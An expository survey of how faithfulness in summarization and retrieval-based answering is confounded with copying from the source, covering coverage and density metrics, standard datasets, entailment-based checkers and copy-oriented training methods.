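# Faithfulness versus copying: telling real gains in factual consistency from more extractive output

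## Faithfulness, abstractiveness and how copying is measured

Many language systems write from a source. A summarizer condenses a news article into a few sentences, a question-answering system answers from retrieved documents, and a research agent (a language model that searches, reads what it finds and writes a report with citations) may draw on dozens of web pages. Readers expect the output to stay within what the source supports, a property researchers call faithfulness. Papers also call it factual consistency, factuality or attribution, sometimes with small differences in meaning.

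Texts written from a source also differ in how much of their wording comes from it. Extractive text copies passages unchanged, while abstractive text gives the content in the writer's own words. Most real output falls between these extremes.

Faithfulness is hard to assess separately from abstractiveness because a system can raise its faithfulness score by copying more. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, pointed out that unless researchers report how extractive a system's output is, readers can't tell whether an improvement came from better paraphrasing or from less paraphrasing. Researchers therefore need to measure both copying and faithfulness. Most of the evidence on both comes from summarization.

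### Faithfulness and truth

A summary is faithful if its source supports what it says, whether or not the source is true. An accurate summary of a mistaken article is therefore faithful but false. A summary can also be true but unfaithful. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that summarized an article about a London mayoral race and added the year, 2016, which was correct but appeared nowhere in the article.

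Maynez and colleagues call unsupported content of this kind an extrinsic hallucination because it comes from outside the source. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material that is in the source, as when a summary of the same article called the candidate Sadiq Khan a former mayor. Annotators also checked the hallucinated summaries against Wikipedia and web searches, and found that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations from these 2020 models were false. A model with better background knowledge would presumably add more true content, so that figure should not be applied to current systems.

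A usable definition of support needs a test that a human judge can apply. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed that a statement *s* is attributable to a source passage *P* if an ordinary listener would agree with the sentence "According to P, s". The judge interprets the statement in context before applying the test. For example, to check "He was 25 years old", the judge must first work out that it refers to George Harrison's age when his first solo album was released. The test permits some reasoning, such as subtracting a birth date from a release date. It does not cover whether *P* is reliable, which Rashkin and colleagues treat as a separate question.

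Automatic measures of faithfulness are mostly based on entailment. One text entails another if a person who read the first would conclude that the second is most likely true. This standard is looser than logical proof, and it is directional, so an article may entail its summary even if the summary does not entail the article. Researchers train classifiers on pairs of texts that people have labelled for entailment. Given a source and then its summary, the classifier estimates the probability that the source supports the summary. A language model can also be prompted to do this.

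Support checkers are useful but far from exact. Maynez and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.43 between an entailment classifier's scores and human judgements of faithfulness, compared with 0.20 for ROUGE-1, a standard score that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written reference summary. Some checkers also give copied wording higher scores simply because it is copied, which makes it harder to separate copying from faithfulness.

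### Why copied text usually passes

A sentence copied whole from the source is nearly always supported, because the source contains it and copying keeps each subject with its verb and each date with its event. Maynez and colleagues noted that this makes entailment scores easy to game, since a document always entails its own first sentence.

Rewording can break any of those links, because the writer has to find new words with the same meaning and, when merging sentences, keep track of who did what and when. In an example from *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020), the source reported that the world's oldest person had died a few weeks after turning 117, and gave the birth date as March 5, 1898. The system wrongly combined these two facts and wrote that the person had died on March 5, 1898.

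A summary made of whole copied sentences can still mislead. In *Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022), annotators examined 1,600 summaries of 100 news articles by 16 extractive systems and found at least one of five kinds of problem in 30.3% of them. In one summary, a sentence beginning "That's why" followed the remark that most climbers fail to reach the top of Everest. In the article, it followed a remark about the rubbish climbers leave behind, so the summary gave the wrong reason.

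That headline figure overstates how often copying produces summaries that the source does not entail. Most of the problems were pronouns with nothing to refer to, connecting words with nothing to connect, or a misleading selection of facts, and Zhang and colleagues count summaries with these problems as entailed. Only two kinds of problem break entailment: pronouns or phrases that point to the wrong thing (3.9% of summaries) and false connections between sentences (1.1%). Together they affect at most 81 of the 1,600 summaries, or about 5%. Two earlier studies that Zhang and colleagues cite found about 30% and 42% of abstractive summaries on the same dataset unfaithful. Copying has a large advantage, and a checker that tests only for entailment will make extractive summaries look almost entirely faithful.

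Faithfulness and copying can therefore combine in four ways, which *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Dreyer, Liu and colleagues, 2021) draws as the corners of a square. Summaries of this invented source sentence can show all four: "the city council voted on tuesday to close the river bridge for repairs until june".

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
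|---|---|---|
| **Mostly copied** | (A) the council voted to close the river bridge until june | (C) the council voted to close the city until june |
| **Partly reworded** | (B) the river bridge will shut for repairs until june | (D) the river bridge will reopen before june |

Dreyer and colleagues call the faithful, extractive corner "trivially factual". Summarization researchers are after the corner that B represents. Even B's mild paraphrase goes slightly beyond its source, turning the council's vote to close the bridge into a prediction that it will shut. Most readers would accept this, but a strict judge might not. The question doesn't arise for A because it copies its source.

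### Coverage, density and novel n-grams

The usual measures of copying come from Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, a paper that introduced a dataset of 1.3 million news articles with summaries from 38 publishers. The authors wanted to describe how differently those publishers summarize. Their method first splits a summary into fragments that also occur in the article:

1. Start at the first word of the summary.
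2. Find every place in the article where that word occurs, and count how many words in a row match from there.
3. Record the longest match as a fragment and move to the first word after it.
4. If the word occurs nowhere in the article, treat it as new and move on by one word.
5. Repeat until the summary ends.

The procedure is greedy, meaning it takes the longest match at each point and never revises an earlier choice. It searches the whole article each time, so the fragments can come from anywhere in it and in any order.

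Write *A* for the article, *S* for the summary, |*S*| for the number of words in the summary, and |*f*| for the number of words in a fragment *f*. The two measures are

Coverage(A, S) = (1 / |S|) × Σ |f|

Density(A, S) = (1 / |S|) × Σ |f|²

where each sum runs over all the fragments. Coverage is the share of the summary's words that lie in some fragment. Density squares the fragment lengths, so that every word counts for as much as the length of the fragment it belongs to. In the example that Grusky and colleagues give, a ten-word summary contains one fragment of three words and another of four. Its coverage is (3 + 4) / 10 = 0.7 and its density is (9 + 16) / 10 = 2.5.

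For text A about the bridge, the procedure starts at "the". The source has "the city" and "the river" but not "the council", so the first fragment is a single word. The second fragment is "council voted", which stops there because the source continues with "on" and the summary with "to". The third is "to close the river bridge" and the last is "until june". The lengths 1, 2, 5 and 2 add up to 10, the full length of the text, so coverage is 1.00. Their squares, 1, 4, 25 and 4, add up to 34, and dividing by 10 gives a density of 3.4.

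A third family of measures uses novel n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words that occur in the summary but not in the source. They are reported as a percentage of all the summary's n-grams. A lower percentage means more copying, so this scale is the reverse of the other two. The four bridge texts score as follows on all three measures.

| Text | Coverage | Density | Novel words | Novel 2-grams | Novel 3-grams | Faithful? |
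|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 3.40 | 0% | 33% | 63% | yes |
| B | 0.78 | 2.78 | 22% | 38% | 57% | yes |
| C | 1.00 | 2.11 | 0% | 38% | 86% | no |
| D | 0.57 | 1.43 | 43% | 67% | 80% | no |

Text C has perfect coverage because every word in it comes from the source, but it is false: the council did not close the city. Grusky and colleagues had this possibility in mind when they introduced density, since rearranged words can convey ideas that the article does not contain. C has a lower density than A and B and the most novel 3-grams of the four texts, because it combines short pieces of the source. But neither measure detects falsehood. A true sentence made from equally short pieces would get the same values.

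Which text counts as copying more can also depend on the measure. A uses no new words and B uses two, but A has the higher share of novel 3-grams because it skips parts of the source in several places, while B copies four words in a row. Anyone who claims that one system is more abstractive than another should name the measure they used.

Density gives more weight to long copied fragments because they contain more of the words, so it differs from the average fragment length, which is how papers often describe it. The four fragments of A average 2.5 words, but A's density is 3.4. *An Empirical Survey on Long Document Summarization* (2022) instead relates density to the average squared length of the fragments, which for A would be 8.5. The formula is a better guide than either description. Density also has no fixed upper limit. A text copied in one piece has a density equal to its length, so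 a 60-word copied passage scores three times as high as a 20-word one, even though both are entirely copied. Density is therefore safest for comparing texts of similar length.

### What distorts the measures

A faithful summary has to reuse source words that have no substitute. A summary of the council's decision, for example, has to mention June and can hardly avoid the word "bridge". Names and numbers therefore raise coverage in any faithful summary, especially when the source is dense with facts, as sports results and company earnings are. Coverage of 0.8 may reflect heavy copying for one kind of document but only the reuse needed for accuracy for another. Comparing systems on the same sources removes much of this problem.

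Stock phrases have a similar effect. Two journalists who have never read each other will both write "according to a spokesman", and all English texts share words like "the" and "of". Because density squares the length of each fragment, a single long expression can raise it considerably. If a 40-word summary contains an eight-word technical term from the source, the term adds 64 / 40 = 1.6 to its density, while eight matching words scattered through the text would add 0.2. *PeerSum* (2022) introduced a dataset of scientific peer reviews and the summaries that senior reviewers write of them. These summaries had lower coverage than those in comparable datasets but longer fragments, and the paper suggests long technical terms as one cause.

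The length of the source matters even more for systems that read many documents, because a longer source is more likely to contain any given word. Suppose the source in the bridge example also included a second article with the sentence "the museum will shut early on friday". The only new words in Text B, "will shut", would then match the source. Text B's coverage would rise from 0.78 to 1.00 and its density from 2.78 to 3.22, although the text is unchanged and the museum has nothing to do with the bridge.

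The same thing happens in real data. *A Large-Scale Multi-Document Summarization Dataset from the Wikipedia Current Events Portal* (2020) pairs short human-written summaries of news events with clusters of articles. Adding more articles from a web archive to the clusters raised coverage, even though the summaries stayed the same, while long copied sequences remained less common than in another dataset of the same kind. Part of the rise may be legitimate, since the added articles often cover the same event and may well contain facts that the first ones lacked. Density and the longer n-grams are less affected than coverage, because long matches seldom arise by chance.

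Density can also understate copying. Dreyer and colleagues show a 15-word sentence that a system copied almost word for word from its source, replacing only "verdict" with "decision" and "which" with "that". An exact copy would have a density of 15. The two swaps split the copied text into fragments of five, five and three words, which lowers the density to 3.9 when measured against the source sentence alone, while coverage is still 0.87. A writer could therefore get a low density by changing a few words. This is one reason why their measure, MINT, also counts matching words that are separated by other words.

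The choice of software also affects the values somewhat. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) reports coverage and density but finds the fragments with a text-comparison routine from Python's standard library, which looks for matching blocks that come in the same order in both texts. On text C, the routine misses "city", which appears earlier in the source than the words around it, and coverage drops from 1.00 to 0.89. Values from two papers are comparable only if the papers split words and match fragments in the same way.

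### The standard datasets

Two collections of news articles dominate this research, and their reference summaries differ widely in how much they copy from the articles. CNN/DailyMail contains close to 290,000 training articles from the two news sites and uses each article's bullet-point highlights as its reference summary. Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018) built XSum in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* from 226,711 BBC articles, using the introductory sentence of each as the summary of the rest.

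Narayan and colleagues counted the novel n-grams in the reference summaries. The CNN and DailyMail parts give nearly the same values.

| Reference summaries | Novel words | Novel 2-grams | Novel 3-grams | Novel 4-grams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 17% | 54% | 72% | 80% |
| DailyMail | 17% | 54% | 72% | 80% |
| XSum | 36% | 83% | 96% | 98% |

CNN/DailyMail is known for copied text, and Grusky and colleagues found higher coverage and density in it than in any other dataset or publication they examined. But its reference summaries are less extractive than that reputation suggests, while the output of systems trained on it is close to pure copying. Durmus and colleagues found that 71% of 3-grams were novel in the references, compared with 7% in summaries from the pointer-generator network, a widely used system that can copy words directly from its input.

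XSum has a different fault. It uses the opening sentence of each article as the summary and the rest as the source, but journalists often put facts in the opening sentence that the rest of the article does not repeat, so the source does not support them. Maynez and colleagues had three annotators judge 500 XSum references, and 76.9% contained content the article did not support. Roit and colleagues later had other raters judge a sample of 100 and got a closely matching result, with only 23.6% fully attributable to the article. A system trained on XSum therefore learns to add unsupported detail.

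For these reasons, Ladhak and colleagues used Gigaword and WikiHow instead of those two collections. The Gigaword task is to write a headline from an article's first sentence, and the WikiHow task is to summarize a paragraph of instructions in one sentence. Both tasks require real rewording, and they considered the references in both datasets much cleaner than XSum's.

### The first measurement of the link

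Researchers had already noticed that systems make more mistakes when they combine several source sentences into one. In FEQA, Durmus and colleagues measured this pattern across systems and datasets. The paper is best known for its support checker of the same name, which generates questions from a summary and tests whether the source yields the same answers. They measured copying first, and that measurement was their reason for building the checker.

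Researchers sorted the summary sentences from five systems by how each one was made. Four of the systems were trained on CNN/DailyMail and three on XSum, with two trained on both. A sentence could be an exact copy of a source sentence, an unbroken part of one, a source sentence with words deleted, or a combination of pieces from several sentences. On CNN/DailyMail, 35% of the pointer-generator network's sentences were exact copies and another 34% were unbroken parts of source sentences. On XSum, no system produced either kind. The same architecture behaved quite differently depending on its training data, and the researchers concluded that the data influence copying more than the model does.

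Crowdworkers then judged faithfulness. The sample for each combination of system and dataset was 1,000 sentences, excluding exact copies and unbroken parts of source sentences because these were almost certain to be faithful. Five annotators first decided whether each sentence made sense, and others then judged 200 of the sensible ones against the source.

| Training data | System | Novel 3-grams | Judged faithful |
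|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | Pointer-generator | 13% | 70% |
| CNN/DailyMail | FastRL | 50% | 68% |
| CNN/DailyMail | BottomUp | 42% | 64% |
| CNN/DailyMail | BertSum | 39% | 95% |
| XSum | Pointer-generator | 97% | 40% |
| XSum | TConv | 99% | 39% |
| XSum | BertSum | 98% | 61% |

Faithfulness falls from 70% on CNN/DailyMail to 40% on XSum for the pointer-generator network, and from 95% to 61% for BertSum, which builds on a pretrained language model. But among the four systems trained on CNN/DailyMail, less copying does not go with lower faithfulness. BertSum used three times as many novel 3-grams as the pointer-generator network and was far more faithful. The evidence for a link between copying and faithfulness therefore comes from comparing datasets, which also differ in other ways, such as how many XSum references are themselves unsupported. Dreyer and colleagues later found that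 models trained on the two datasets still differ in faithfulness when made to copy about equally, so copying cannot explain the whole gap in the table.

Excluding copied sentences also matters. If all the exact copies and unbroken parts from the pointer-generator network were faithful, its overall rate on CNN/DailyMail would be about 91%, instead of the 70% measured without them. Roughly 70 of those 91 points would come from sentences the system hadn't reworded. The same calculation raises BertSum's rate only from 95% to 96%. Including copied sentences would therefore shrink the gap between the two systems from 25 points to five.

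### Training on a support reward

Reinforcement learning can also train systems to be faithful by using a support checker directly. The model writes a text, a scoring program assigns it a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward texts more likely. A support reward is a reward given for text that a support checker accepts.

Roit and colleagues use as their reward the logarithm of the probability that an entailment classifier assigns to "the article entails this summary", given once, when the summary is complete. The classifier sees only the article and the new summary, so the method needs no human-written references, and the unsupported references in XSum can do no further harm at this stage.

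A reward for entailment alone leaves out everything else that makes a summary good. The authors therefore start from a model that has already learned to summarize and add a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For each word it compares the probability under the model in training with the probability under the starting model, and it lowers the reward when the new model has come to favour that word more strongly. The two parts combine as

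reward = (1 − α) × entailment reward + α × log(starting probability / current probability)

where α sets the strength of the penalty. Roit and colleagues trained one version with α = 0.1 and another with α = 0.2.

The entailment part of this formula does not distinguish a careful paraphrase from a copied opening sentence, and the copy is easier to produce. The penalty discourages the model from copying more only to the extent that the starting model did not already copy. Roit and colleagues expected that a model trained this way might start copying or leaving out detail, and reported coverage, density and summary length alongside their faithfulness scores so that readers could check.

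## Deciding how much copying a task should allow

Roit and colleagues checked their summarizers for copying, which they saw as a possible fault. But a tool that finds the relevant clauses of a contract is supposed to copy. A gain in faithfulness that comes entirely from copying is useful in that tool, but has little value in a system meant to explain the contract to a tenant. Researchers should decide how much copying a task allows before they measure anything, because they can easily find reasons to tolerate it after seeing the scores.

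### The case for copying

Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, make copying an explicit goal for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, with medicine particularly in mind. A patient who asks about a rare disease can't judge whether the answer matches the documents, and a clinician may not know the disease well enough either. A model that restates a document may mix in what it learned in training. Copying makes this less likely, and the reader can check a copied sentence by finding the same words in the source.

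They started with RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which annotators marked unsupported words. Across 839 questions and six models, the models with higher coverage and density had fewer words marked. Six models is a small sample, and they differ in more than copying, but a comparison of individual sentences shows the same pattern. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) opposes copying as a training goal, yet it reports that 12.2% of the sentences models wrote themselves were unsupported, against 1.9% of copied ones, based on human labels of RAGTruth's answers.

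Long and colleagues first designed three ways of prompting a model to copy. In CP-Order, the model extracts relevant sentences word for word and puts them in a sensible order. CP-Link adds linking sentences of at most 15 words between them. CP-Refine is looser: one model writes an answer, another criticizes it, and the writer revises it for up to five rounds or until it reaches a copying score of 0.99. The score is

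copying score = 0.6 × coverage + the smaller of (density^0.25 / 4) and 0.4

To pass, an answer needs coverage of at least 0.98, and even at full coverage it needs a density of about 6. Above a density of about 6.6, longer fragments do not raise the score further.

With DeepSeek-V3, the largest of the four models tested, answers from a prompt that asked for citations scored 75 out of 100 for faithfulness, averaged across two support checkers. CP-Link raised the score to 81, CP-Refine to 89 and CP-Order to 91. CP-Refine also produced the most fluent text, while CP-Order's text was less fluent than the answers from the citation prompt. Part of the rise in faithfulness may come from the checkers favouring copied wording.

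They then trained smaller models to prefer high-copying answers:

1. DeepSeek-V3 writes six answers to each question, three from ordinary prompts and three from the copying prompts.
2. Filters remove answers that do badly on faithfulness, copying, relevance or fluency.
3. A language model compares the remaining answers in pairs, looking for altered facts and invented connections, and the results give each answer a rating.
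4. The best copying answer becomes the preferred one. If the dataset supplies a correct final answer, the pipeline appends it to the preferred text and appends wrong final answers to the other copying texts, which join the ordinary answers as rejected examples.
5. Direct preference optimization, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, makes the preferred text more likely relative to the rejected text.

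The whole training set came from 365 questions, each giving about five pairs. Competing methods used between 10,000 and 32,580 examples.

The main test was FaithEval, whose documents contain deliberately false statements. An answer counts as correct if it matches the document, so the test measures faithfulness, not truth. The trained version of Llama-3-8B scored 92.8%, against 80.2% for the best competing method. Mistral-7B scored 89.3% against 77.1%, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 92.6% against 68.1%. Training also helped when the documents were true. On two other datasets, average accuracy across the three models rose from 90.3% to 95.7%.

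Copying explains only part of these gains. Of the 365 training questions, 241 came from FaithEval itself. The test excluded those questions, but the competing methods had not trained on FaithEval at all. On ConFiQA, another dataset with false documents, a competitor had the advantage of training on the dataset, and it beat the copying model by five to eight points on Llama-3-8B and roughly matched it on Mistral-7B. The appended answers mattered too, since without them accuracy often fell close to that of the untrained model. Removing the copying answers from the training data also lowered the results, so those answers helped too.

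More copying was not always better. CoCoLex, a method that steers a model towards copying as it writes, reached a coverage of 0.99 and a density of 50 on Llama-3-8B, but only 69.2% accuracy on FaithEval. The model that Long and colleagues trained had a coverage of 0.84 and a density of 10.5. They describe CoCoLex's behaviour as blind copying, while their own model seems to have learned which passages to copy.

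That skill helps only if some passage contains the answer. On medical questions where experts agreed from the start, training raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 75% to 87%. On questions where the experts initially disagreed, Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose only from 49% to 51%, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 46% to 45%.

### What rewording is for

Many questions have no passage that answers them. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, compared answers at five distances from their sources:

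- An extractive answer is a list of source snippets.
- A quoted answer joins exact quotations with as few other words as possible.
- A paraphrased answer gives the same information as its quotations in new words.
- An entailed answer may also drop details and draw conclusions, provided the cited quotations support them.
- An abstractive answer may add claims without citations.

One question was whether the directors of two films came from the same country, which couldn't be determined from either director's biography alone. The quoted answer contained four statements about the films and their directors but no direct answer. The paraphrased answer also lacked one, because a paraphrase in this strict sense can't add a conclusion. The entailed answer began with "No" and identified one director as Argentine and the other as British.

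Condensing requires the same freedom. For a question about how often a person with diabetes should check their blood sugar, the quoted answer combined nine quotations, including instructions for using a test strip, while the entailed answer covered the advice in four sentences. Quoted answers averaged 57 words, paraphrased ones 60 and entailed ones 33.

The source's wording can be hard for a lay reader to understand. One quoted answer to a question about how to explain the hierarchy of the Episcopal Church to a third-grader used the words "synodical" and "bicameral". *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025) reports a randomized study in which 4,563 people read original or simplified texts from fields such as biomedicine, law and finance, then answered multiple-choice questions. Those with the simplified text got 3.9 percentage points more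 of the questions right and found the task somewhat easier. The gain in correct answers was modest, but it persisted when readers could not look back at the text.

Readers of news summaries seem to gain much less from rewording. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023), annotators compared summaries by freelance writers with more extractive ones by Instruct Davinci, an OpenAI model. They rated the more abstractive summary more informative only 51.1% of the time, which is close to chance. One annotator who had also written abstractive summaries for the study preferred the model's 57% of the time. Annotators in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (2022) preferred GPT-3's summaries of BBC articles to those of two systems that copied less.

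If annotators don't mind copying, a model trained on their preferences can learn to do little else. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), labellers were told to penalize inaccuracy and redundancy, but were not told to penalize copying. The resulting models copied whole sentences 98% of the time on CNN/DailyMail. The paper says such a model has "degenerated to copying", but adds that it "at least does not lie". Copying is a failure here only if the summaries were supposed to use new wording, which the labellers' instructions didn't specify.

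### Usefulness against ease of checking

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, found that the systems with the most accurate citations seemed the least useful. They put 1,450 questions to four search engines that write cited answers and had 34 annotators judge the answers. Citation recall was the share of statements about the world that their citations fully supported. Citation precision was the share of citations that supported their statement. A partially supporting citation counted only if the statement needed it in combination with others. Annotators also rated on a five-point scale how helpful and informative each answer seemed. The researchers also used BLEU, a score based on shared runs of words, to measure how closely statements matched the supporting passages.

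| System | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 | 44.1 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 | 30.0 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 | 22.3 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 | 28.6 |

The correlation between precision and usefulness is −0.96. Liu and colleagues suggest that copying causes this, because copied text is nearly always supported but may not answer the question. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution from its sources.

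Four systems are too few to establish this, and their usefulness ratings all lie within 0.28 points of each other. Precision rises with BLEU across the four (a correlation of 0.80), but this is due to Bing Chat. Among the other three, perplexity.ai copies least and has the highest precision. In the Bing Chat example, the system also failed to choose relevant text, and a well-chosen copied passage might have scored well on both counts.

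Worledge and colleagues controlled copying better. GPT-4 wrote a quoted answer to each question and then rewrote it in the paraphrased, entailed and abstractive styles, so all four versions started from the same quotations. The study also included the snippets themselves, GPT-4 answers written without sources and cited afterwards, and answers from Google's Gemini. Thirty-one annotators judged answers to 480 questions, including ordinary web searches, medical questions and questions that required combining several facts. The support rates below are calculated from the paper's counts of sentences that their citations did not fully support.

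| Type of answer | Average words | Sentences fully supported | Citations per cited sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted | 57 | 90% | 1.19 |
| Paraphrased | 60 | 89% | 1.33 |
| Entailed | 33 | 85% | 1.90 |
| Abstractive | 38 | 76% | 1.75 |
| GPT-4, cited afterwards | 34 | 43% | 3.14 |

According to the paper's summary, support falls by as much as 50% as answers become more abstractive. Most of that fall comes from adding unsourced claims or looking for citations after writing. Going from quoted to entailed answers lowers support by only about five points and makes the answers much shorter.

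Rewording more clearly increases checking time. Annotators took over 40% longer to check a paraphrased sentence than a quoted one, and up to three times as long for some abstractive answers. The faults were also harder to see. About two thirds of the unsupported sentences in quoted answers had no citation, which a reader notices at once. In entailed answers, about two thirds of the unsupported sentences had a relevant citation that supported only part of the sentence.

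Perceived usefulness rose with abstraction, by as much as 200% according to Worledge and colleagues. On their scale from 1 to 3, a 200% rise would mean going from the lowest possible average to the highest, so the direction is more reliable than the size. Only about a quarter of the quoted answers sampled got less than the top rating. For those, the entailed version of the same answer got the top rating about 90% of the time, and the paraphrased version about 65%. Letting the model condense and draw conclusions therefore fixed most of the shortfalls in quoted answers.

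A reworded answer can also be shown beside copied evidence. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), 162 people judged AI-generated answers about three science articles. About 30% of the answers were deliberately wrong. One group had the full article, another had three retrieved paragraphs, and a third had an explanation written by a language model. Correct judgements took 46, 33 and 25 seconds on average, respectively. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but people with the explanations accepted 86.5% of the answers, though only about 70% were right, and caught fewer of the wrong ones. The model was told to justify each answer, so this is evidence against persuasive explanations more than against rewording. The retrieved paragraphs saved time without making people too trusting, although the full article may still be safer for answers that summarize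 several points.

Making text easier to check protects only the readers who check it. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), users hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every platform tested, yet most were satisfied with the answers. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 22 of 63 people who had briefly tried a literature-review tool would accept its summaries and reports without further checking. Such readers need the text to be correct as written. Where mistakes would be serious, this favours either copying or checking reworded text before readers see it.

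### Choosing a level for the task

| Task | Copying to accept | Quotation marks | Costlier error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation-like: finding clauses, rulings or entries in a patient's record | Nearly everything | Always | Changed wording, or a passage torn from its context |
| Plain summary of one document | Whole sentences, if they are relevant and clear | For people's words and distinctive phrases | An unsupported fact |
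| Synthesis of several sources | Key evidence, but not the conclusions | Around the key evidence | An unsupported conclusion if the stakes are high, otherwise a missing one |

Density is a better guide to these levels than coverage. The freelance writer who preferred the model's summaries had a coverage of 0.86 and a density of 2.5. The model trained by Long and colleagues had almost the same coverage, 0.84, but four times the density. In the quoted answers of Worledge and colleagues, 82% of the words were in quotations averaging 14.5 words, which implies a density of roughly 12 or more. A density around 10 or above is normal for a quotation-like task, while a person summarizing news in their own words can keep it to 2 or 3. These reference points come from texts of different lengths, so a project should set its own limit from good human answers to the same task.

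In quotation-like tasks, a gain in faithfulness from more copying is a real gain. Quotation marks make the gain easy to verify, because a program can match the quoted words against the source. But an exact quotation can still mislead. One quoted answer in the study by Worledge and colleagues stated that the right to property in India is a legal right but not a fundamental one. The source contained those words only as an option in a multiple-choice question. The reader therefore also needs the surrounding text.

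A plain summary can contain a lot of copying, since the news studies found little demand for new wording and an invented fact does more harm than a copied sentence. Less copying should be allowed if the summary must be very short or its readers are not specialists. Putting quotation marks around every copied clause would make the summary tiresome to read without shortening it or simplifying its vocabulary. If the goal of a project is to improve paraphrasing, however, copying has to count against the system even when readers wouldn't object.

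A synthesis made up only of accurate quotations may leave the reader to draw the conclusions the system was meant to draw. For a list of gift ideas, a vague or missing conclusion is worse than an unsupported one, which does little harm. For medical or legal advice, an unsupported conclusion is worse, and the system should decline to conclude if its sources don't settle the matter. If they do settle it, the system should state the conclusion in new words and quote the supporting passages beside it. Researchers should then measure copying separately in the conclusions and the quotations, because long quotations raise the density of the whole text even when the conclusions contain no copying.

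## Checking support when the checker favours copied text

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so most comparisons of faithfulness rely on an automatic support checker. Copying can raise a checker's scores because copied text is more often supported. But a checker may also give higher scores for shared wording itself, so that copying raises the score even if the text is no more faithful.

A formula keeps the two apart. Let *s* be the share of a system's claims that the source supports, *a* the share of supported claims that the checker accepts, and *b* the share of unsupported claims that it wrongly accepts. Then

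score = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Copying that makes a text more faithful raises *s*. A checker that relies on shared wording has a higher *a* and a higher *b* for copied claims, so more copying raises its score even when *s* stays the same.

### How support checkers work

Many entailment classifiers can't read a long document at once, so they compare the claim with one piece at a time and keep the highest score. A claim that combines facts from distant passages may then fail on every piece. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested one checker, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, on a set of Wikipedia claims. It wrongly rejected 16% of the supported claims when it read whole documents and 36% when it read them in pieces.

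FactCC is an entailment classifier trained on artificial examples. Its developers took sentences from the source articles and altered them by rule, adding errors to some. In the bridge example, such a rule might change "until june" to "until july". Training examples are easy to make this way, but every claim starts out as a source sentence, so the data probably contains little free rewording.

Dependency arc entailment (DAE) checks whether the source supports the grammatical links between pairs of words, such as a verb and its object. In text C, "the council voted to close the city until june", the source does not support the link between "close" and "city". DAE can therefore locate an error as well as detect it.

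Like FEQA, question-answering metrics such as QuestEval answer the same questions from the summary and from the source, then compare the answers. For the question of what the council voted to close, the answer from text C is "the city" and the answer from the source is "the river bridge". The metric also has to match answers that mean the same thing but are worded differently.

A prompted language model receives the source, the claim and a set of instructions. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of clinical answers that quote guidelines, instructs the model to treat the quotation as the only evidence and to reason before it judges. The model may use the original question to work out which patient a claim concerns, but not as evidence. If the quotation contradicts any point in the claim, the verdict is "contradicted", and if two verdicts are equally plausible, the model must choose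 the less favourable one. The MiniCheck models are smaller language models trained specifically to check whether a source supports a claim.

A search program that chooses the checker's passages can also introduce bias. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) compared a word-matching search method with a language model at finding the passage behind each of 1,375 answers. On the half of the answers with the most word overlap, both ranked the right passage first 89% of the time. On the quarter with the least, word matching did so 30% of the time and the language model 53%. A checker that relies on word matching for its evidence may reject a well-supported paraphrase because the search missed the right passage.

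### Scores that rise with coverage

Ladhak and colleagues compared five versions of BART, a pretrained language model, on Gigaword headlines. One version was trained on all the data, and the other four on examples with different amounts of copying. The researchers plotted each version's average coverage against its average scores from an entailment classifier, FactCC and DAE. All three scores were positively correlated with coverage. The paper gives no correlation coefficients, which would be imprecise with only five systems.

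We cannot tell from this correlation whether the checkers are biased. Human judges also tended to find the more extractive systems more faithful, so a perfect checker would have given those systems higher scores too. To separate bias from real differences in faithfulness, researchers need claims whose support is already known. They can then see whether the checker scores copied and reworded claims differently.

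### Evidence for the shortcut

*Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) came closer, using human ratings of summaries from 16 systems trained on CNN/DailyMail. FactCC's scores had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the human ratings but 0.59 with density. DAE's correlations were 0.38 and 0.76. Density alone predicted the human ratings about as well as DAE and better than FactCC.

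If faithfulness were the only link between DAE and density, their correlation should be roughly the product of their correlations with faithfulness. With human ratings as the measure of faithfulness, that product is about 0.38 × 0.38, or 0.14. Noise in the ratings makes this estimate too low, but the ratings would have to be extremely noisy to explain the actual correlation of 0.76.

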